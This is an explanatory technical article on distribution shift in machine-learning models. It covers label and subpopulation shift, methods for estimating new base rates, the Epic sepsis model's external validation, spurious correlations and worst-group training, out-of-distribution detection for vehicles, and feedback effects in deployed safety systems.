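Forecasts of how a language model will behave assume that future requests will resemble those in the test. Every measurement of a trained model depends on a similar assumption, which often fails because seasons, patients, roads and users change. The model can then perform worse, or appear to, even though the model itself hasn't changed.

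### Three kinds of change

Let p stand for probabilities in the training data and q for probabilities in use, with x the input and y the correct label. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct answer for any given input does not:

q(x, y) = q(x) × p(y given x)

Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model that trains on daytime images and then works at night. In label shift, the classes become more or less common, but each class looks the same as before:

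q(x, y) = q(y) × p(x given y)

In subpopulation shift, the data are a mixture of groups whose proportions change. If P_g is the distribution of cases within group g, and α_g is that group's share of the training data, then

p = sum over groups of α_g × P_g becomes q = sum over groups of β_g × P_g

where β_g is the group's share in use. Label shift is the special case in which the groups are the classes.

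Developers need to know which kind of shift they face because each needs a different correction. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a model that predicts pneumonia from a cough. Suppose 90% of people with pneumonia cough and 10% of other people do. When 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, a patient with a cough has a 0.9% chance of having it. If an epidemic raises the share of patients with pneumonia to 5%, that chance rises to 32%. Pneumonia causes the same symptoms as before, so this is label shift, and a developer who assumed covariate shift would leave the prediction at 0.9%.

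Hodge and colleagues also describe concept shift, in which the correct label for the same input changes, as when doctors adopt a new definition of a disease. Adjusting for the mix of cases cannot correct for this.

### When rare cases become common

Training makes a model more accurate on common cases but allows more errors on rare ones. The National Academies point out that the error rate therefore rises if the rare cases become common. Their example is a medical imaging system that is trained on a university hospital's patients and then used in a hospital that treats mainly veterans or people from rural areas.

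Suppose model A is wrong on 1% of common cases and 20% of rare ones. If rare cases make up 1% of the mix, its average error is 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 20%, or 1.19%. If their share rises to 10%, its average error is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20%, or 2.9%. Model B is wrong on 1.5% of common cases but only 5% of rare ones.

| Rare share of the mix | Error of model A | Error of model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.19% | 1.54% |
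| 3.2% | 1.61% | 1.61% |
| 10% | 2.90% | 1.85% |

A developer who tested both models on the original mix would choose A, but the other model would perform better once rare cases made up more than about 3% of the total.

The mix can also change in the other direction. Suppose a hospital's infection detector has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%, and better hygiene cuts the infection rate from 5% to 0.5%. For every 10,000 patients, the results are:

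| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Infected patients | 500 | 50 |
| Infections detected | 450 | 45 |
| False alarms | 475 | 498 |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| Precision | 49% | 8% |
| Accuracy | 94.8% | 95.0% |

Half of the alarms used to lead nurses to an infection, but now only one in twelve does. Accuracy has risen slightly, so anyone tracking only accuracy would miss the problem. The model's predicted probabilities are also too high now. The prior-correction formula from the discussion of resampling can correct them, but only if the new base rate is known.

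### Finding the new base rate without labels

Labels for new cases may arrive months late or not at all. If only the base rate has changed, a developer can still estimate it from how often the model raises an alarm. Some of the alarms come from real events and some from other cases:

alarm rate = recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate)

Solving for the base rate gives

base rate = (alarm rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

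Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* points out that the estimator fails if the recall equals the false-positive rate, because the alarms then carry no information.

Lipton and colleagues describe a pneumonia model that flags 0.1% of patients in summer, when 0.1% have the disease, and 5% in January. Suppose the model detects 60% of cases, which makes its false-positive rate 0.04%. If both rates stay the same in January, the share of patients with pneumonia is (0.05 − 0.0004) / (0.6 − 0.0004), or about 8.3%. This is higher than the 5% it flagged because the model misses 40% of cases.

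Their method, black-box shift estimation, extends this calculation to any number of classes. It uses a confusion matrix C, a table of how often the model predicts class i when the true class is j, measured on labelled data from before the change:

share of new cases predicted as class i = sum over classes j of C_ij × w_j

Here w_j is the new share of class j divided by its old share. Solving these equations gives all the ratios at once. This works even if the classifier is biased or badly calibrated, as long as the equations have a unique solution.

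In 2002, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, proposed using the predicted probabilities themselves. Their procedure is an instance of expectation-maximisation (EM), a general technique for data with missing labels:

1. Start with the base rate in the training data.
2. Correct the model's probability for every new case to the current base rate.
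3. Take the average of the corrected probabilities as the new base rate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the answer stops changing.

Suppose a model trained on balanced data gives two of ten new cases a probability of 0.9 and the other eight a probability of 0.1. The average, 26%, is the first estimate of the new base rate. Correcting the probabilities to that base rate lowers the average to 18%. Repeating the correction with each new average lowers the estimate to 15% and eventually to 12.5%, where it settles.

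Saerens and colleagues tested both approaches on artificial data, using a neural network trained on equal numbers of two classes. When one class made up 20% of the new cases, EM estimated 21.4% and the confusion matrix method estimated 24.2%. When it made up 10%, the estimates were 14.7% and 18.1%, so both methods overestimated more when the class was rarer. Correcting the predictions with EM still raised accuracy at 10%, from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% that the true base rate would have given.

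*A Primer on Domain Adaptation* (2020) reports results on three medical datasets in which the true base rate was 20%. The estimated rates were 24.8% for diabetes, 18.0% for breast disease and 24.6% for liver disease. Accuracy rose by about eight or nine percentage points for diabetes and liver disease, but by less than one for breast disease, where the model was already right 91% of the time.

*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) explains that EM needs well-calibrated probabilities because it treats the model's outputs as the true probabilities. According to *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, 2026), EM with suitable calibration had been the best method, but the paper's own method did better on two standard sets of small images. Neither set resembles data in which only one example in ten thousand contains the event.

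### Why the estimate fails for rare classes

When an event is very rare, nearly all alarms are false, and a small error in the measured false-positive rate can be larger than the base rate. For example, suppose the hazard detector has 99% recall and a measured false-positive rate of 1%, and the true base rate is 0.01%. If the false-positive rate is actually 1.02%, the formula gives a base rate of 0.03%, three times the true value, and if it is actually 0.98%, the formula gives an impossible base rate of −0.01%.

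Even with 250,000 labelled safe windows, the estimated false-positive rate would typically be off by 0.02 percentage points. The developers would need at least 100 million such windows to estimate the base rate to within a tenth of its value, and with that many they could probably have counted the hazards directly.

For black-box shift estimation, Lipton and colleagues prove an upper bound on the squared error of the ratios w. The bound grows as 1/σ², where σ measures how far the confusion matrix is from being impossible to invert. Even for a perfect classifier, σ is only as large as the rarest class's share of the training data. If that share falls from 10% to 0.01%, the bound becomes a million times looser. Part of this increase comes from dividing by the tiny training share when computing w. Counting a perfect classifier's alarms would still give the new base rate, but real classifiers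 also raise false alarms.

A survey of COVID-19 antibodies in Spain shows how much uncertainty about a test's false-positive rate can affect an estimate of prevalence. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, assumed that 5% of the survey's 61,075 participants tested positive. The test's recall was about 82%, and its measured false-positive rate was zero, with a confidence interval reaching 3.5%. About 6.1% of people had antibodies if there were no false positives, but only about 1.9% did if the rate was 3.5%. Even a sample this large does not remove uncertainty about the test's error rates.

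Developers should therefore report a range. Li, Han and Ma (2026), in *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*, put a confidence interval around each entry in the confusion matrix and each predicted share, and then find every set of ratios that fits within all the intervals. On text, photographs and driving images, this gave narrower ranges than an earlier method with the same guarantee. However, if a class is so rare in the training data that the lower limits for all its entries are zero, its ratio has no upper limit. Developers can then see from the width of the range that they need labels.

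All these methods also depend on pure label shift. If a new camera raised the detector's false-positive rate from 1% to 1.1%, the estimated base rate would jump from 0.01% to about 0.11%, even if hazards were no more common. Labelling a small random sample of alarms would be a good check on whether precision had changed as the estimate implies.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records to many American hospitals, developed a widely used model that warns of sepsis. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it at the University of Michigan's hospitals and published the results in 2021 as *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of 38,455 hospital stays (about 7%). At the threshold they studied, the model raised an alarm in 6,971 stays and detected 843 of the sepsis cases,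 so its recall was 33% and its precision 12%. Its AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

A change in base rate can explain only part of this. If sepsis had been twice as common, the same recall and false-positive rate would have given a precision of about 23%. But a change in base rate alone (label shift) leaves recall and the AUC unchanged, so the low AUC must have another cause.

One possible explanation is that Michigan treated more of the patients whose sepsis is hard to recognise, which would be subpopulation shift. Another is a difference in the definition of sepsis, which would act like concept shift. A third is that the original evaluation was too generous, in which case there may have been no shift. Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before sepsis began. An evaluation that also counted later scores could reward a model for detecting that doctors had already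 started to respond. Repeating the Michigan analysis on data from the hospitals where Epic developed the model would help to separate these explanations.

Better evidence of shift comes from the spring of 2020. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021) found that the model's daily alerts rose by 43% around the time the virus arrived, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Alerts per patient therefore more than doubled. Finlayson and colleagues reported in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that Michigan switched the model off that April because of spurious alerts. Severe COVID-19 can cause sepsis, so some of the extra alerts elsewhere may have been correct.

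### Misleading cues

A change in the mix of situations is especially harmful when a model relies on a cue that worked only in the old mix. The National Academies mention a system that was built to tell bears from dogs and used snow in the background as important evidence for a bear. Researchers call this link between snow and bears a spurious correlation. Imbalanced data makes a model more likely to rely on such a cue, because examples where the cue fails are rare.

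Waterbirds, a standard test, consists of photographs of land birds and water birds that researchers pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Of its 4,795 training images, 4,555 show a bird on its usual background, so a model that used only the background would be right on 95% of them. In the other 240 images, the background suggests the wrong kind of bird, and just 56 of those show water birds on land. If the model were then used on images where half the birds appeared on the unusual background, it would do no better than guessing.

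Ordinary testing does not reveal that a model relies on a spurious cue, because a random test set contains the same cue. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that, for a class of simple models, avoiding such a cue trades off against achieving a low test loss, so using the cue can be the better strategy while the mix stays the same. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports that, with strong cues, ordinary training gave almost perfect accuracy on the common groups and almost zero on the rare ones. Choosing settings by overall validation accuracy favoured such models.

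### Larger networks can rely on cues more

*An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) found that giving rare groups more weight is less effective at discouraging the shortcut in larger networks. The researchers weighted each group in inverse proportion to its size and measured the error on the group with the highest error. One task was to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which blond men are rare. This worst-group error was 25.6% in the smallest network and rose above 60% as the network grew, while average error fell. On Waterbirds, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, compared with 42.4% for the best model large enough to fit every training image.

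A small network cannot fit the 240 heavily weighted exceptions unless it learns something about the birds, but a large one can memorise them and use the background for the 4,555 ordinary images. The weights then lose their effect, as they do in long training. When Sagawa and colleagues made the groups equal in size in an artificial dataset, large models did better than small ones even on the worst group. With equal groups, a model that relied on the shortcut would have to memorise half the data.

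This suggests dropping images from the common groups instead of adding weight to the rare ones. A large network trained on less than 5% of the images, with groups of equal size, did about as well as a small network trained on all of them. Without weights, networks of every size did badly on the worst group, so the result doesn't show that small models are better in general.

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) tested 194 models that interpret images and text. In comparisons where only model size differed, larger models were 2.6% more accurate on ordinary photographs. They were 4.2% less accurate on the lowest-accuracy group of images in UrbanCars, a test in which both the background and a nearby object are misleading. The size and curation of the training data predicted robustness more reliably than model size did. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected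 124 misleading patterns from real images and found that even leading models often relied on them. Further training on synthetic counterexamples helped models handle misleading patterns they had not seen, but reduced their overall performance.

### Training for the worst group

If developers cannot predict the future mix, they can try to limit the error under every possible mix. An average over groups is never higher than its largest member, so the most harmful mix is one made up entirely of the group with the highest loss. Protecting against all mixes therefore means choosing the model with the smallest value of

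worst-group loss = maximum over groups of (mean loss within the group)

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) continually moves weight towards groups with high loss. It needs a group label for every training example.

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared group DRO with simpler methods on Waterbirds, CelebA, a set of online comments and a set of sentence pairs. These are the averages over the four datasets:

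| Training method | Group labels in training | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 73.5% |
| Classes cut to equal size | No | 69.6% |
| Batches balanced by class | No | 76.2% |
| Batches balanced by group | Yes | 78.4% |
| Groups cut to equal size | Yes | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 80.5% |

Group DRO's lead comes entirely from the sentence-pair dataset. On the other three datasets, cutting the groups to equal size averaged 82.2%, compared with 81.3% for group DRO, and took about an eighth of the time per pass through the data. This result is useful for developers with hundreds or thousands of examples in the smallest group. With only three recordings of a hazard, cutting would leave three examples per group.

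Every method in the comparison used group labels in the validation set to choose the final model. Without them, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 percentage points. This looks like a serious obstacle for safety, where the dangerous groups are often unlabelled.

In *Change is Hard*, the largest benchmark of such changes, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained more than 10,000 models using 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. Models chosen by overall accuracy had worst-group accuracy 15.0 percentage points lower, on average, than the best possible choice. Models chosen by accuracy on the worst class were only 1.8 points below the best, and choosing them required no group labels. A hazard detector's developers already have class labels, so they could choose models this way without collecting more labels.

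With no group labels at all, ordinary training averaged 59.9% on the worst group, and the best method reached 66.2%. The leading methods all retrained the last layer on balanced data. Yang and colleagues then balanced the features and the last layer separately, and measured the gain in worst-group accuracy for four kinds of shift:

| What differs between training and use | Balancing the last layer | Balancing the features |
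|---|---|---|
| A misleading cue stops working | +8.1 | −0.3 |
| Rare classes become common | +11.9 | −0.2 |
| Rare attributes become common | 0.0 | +1.1 |
| New attributes appear | −0.4 | −0.4 |

An attribute here is a property other than the class, such as the setting of a photograph. The methods help when the network has already learned useful features but combines them badly. They help little when the setting is rare and not at all when it is unseen, and a pedestrian in fog resembles these cases. Better worst-group accuracy also tended to come with lower precision on the worst class, so a safety team would get more false alarms along with the gain.

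Newer methods have raised the scores. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) combines several classifiers trained to draw different boundaries, so that some may suit the smaller groups. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, August 2026) reports a worst-group accuracy of 93.1% on Waterbirds, 89.3% on CelebA and 78.7% on the online comments. Its average across the three is 87.0%, compared with 83.9% for the best earlier method that had access to the same labels, although the earlier figures come from studies with different procedures.

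ProME first splits the training data in half by how strongly each example resembles its own class, on the theory that examples that contradict a cue will resemble their class less. It penalises the network for doing better on one half than the other. It then retrains the last layer of several saved versions of the network on validation data with group labels, and keeps the version that does best on its worst group.

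A controlled test suggests that retraining the last layer accounts for much of the improvement. Before this step, worst-group accuracy was 69.0% when the split came from a separate network and 78.9% when it came from the network being trained. Afterwards, the two versions scored 90.3% and 90.6%, a difference well within the variation between runs. The best current results therefore still depend on labelled examples of the rare groups, if only in the validation set.

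The National Academies recommend research on systems that adapt during use, for example by switching between models as conditions change. A car could use one model by day and another in heavy rain. The car would then need to recognise heavy rain reliably, and that prediction can fail too.

### Rare or new?

Developers often add a detector that makes the system act cautiously when an input falls outside its training data. Hodge and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a traffic sign might be unfamiliar to a car designed for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside the car's operational design domain, the conditions the car was designed to handle. A rare European sign is within that domain, so the car should handle it, but the training data may have contained too few examples for the model to learn it.

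Many detectors cannot tell these cases apart, because they measure something both share. Some flag inputs that lie far from most of the training data, as a rare sign does. Others flag inputs on which the classifier is unsure, and it tends to be unsure about rare signs too. Hodge and colleagues cite a comparison of 20 methods in which many failed to distinguish new inputs from familiar ones the classifier had misclassified.

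Suppose that in a million driving windows, 1,000 contain a rare but known situation and 10 contain something new. A detector that flags 90% of both, and 0.1% of ordinary windows, raises about 1,900 alarms, of which only nine involve something new. If the car stops at every alarm, it will stop in hundreds of situations it was trained for, such as when an ambulance needs it to move aside.

Networks can also fail to recognize that an object is new. The National Academies explain that networks learn only the features their training task requires. A network that separates cars from pedestrians by height and speed may never learn to represent texture, so it could mistake a rolled-up carpet on the road for something familiar. Developers can test a detector by withholding some known objects from training, but the result applies after deployment only if the new objects resemble the withheld ones,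 which nobody can check in advance.

A more useful design would estimate separately whether the input is outside the domain and how reliable the model is on inputs of that kind. The system can also respond gradually. The National Academies suggest that a car that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead with confidence should slow down and get a better view, and should leave a wide margin if the object is new and seems able to move.

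### Systems that change their own data

A safety system that works prevents some of the events it predicts, which changes the data its developers will use to judge and retrain it. Suppose 300 of 10,000 patients will deteriorate without treatment. A new model flags 240 of them, along with 970 patients who would have been fine. Treatment prevents deterioration in 180 of the 240, so the other 60 deteriorate, along with the 60 the model missed.

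| | True performance | What the records show |
|---|---|---|
| Deteriorations | 300 | 120 |
| Recall | 80% | 50% |
| Precision | 20% | 5% |

The hospital could conclude that the model has failed, even though it has prevented 180 deteriorations. Retraining on these records would be worse than doing nothing because, as in the earlier example of patients whom doctors treated in time, those with the clearest warning signs would look safer than they are. Their risk would appear to be 5% instead of 20%. The prior-correction formula can't fix this, because the patients who still deteriorate differ from those who would have deteriorated without the model. Their symptoms are fainter or their illness is harder to treat.

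Withholding a random 5% of the alarms would give an unbiased sample of what happens without them, since each of those patients could be counted as 20. But 12 of the 240 patients in real danger would then get no alarm, and treatment would have saved nine of them. Few hospitals would accept that, but they can instead run a new model silently before anyone acts on it, or introduce it at different times on different wards.

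The same process makes solved hazards rare in new driving logs. Once a software update teaches a fleet to avoid cars reversing out of driveways, the recent data will contain few collisions or emergency stops of that kind. If the team retrains only on recent data, the fleet could lose the skill and the collisions could return, so the team has to keep the old recordings in both the training set and the tests.
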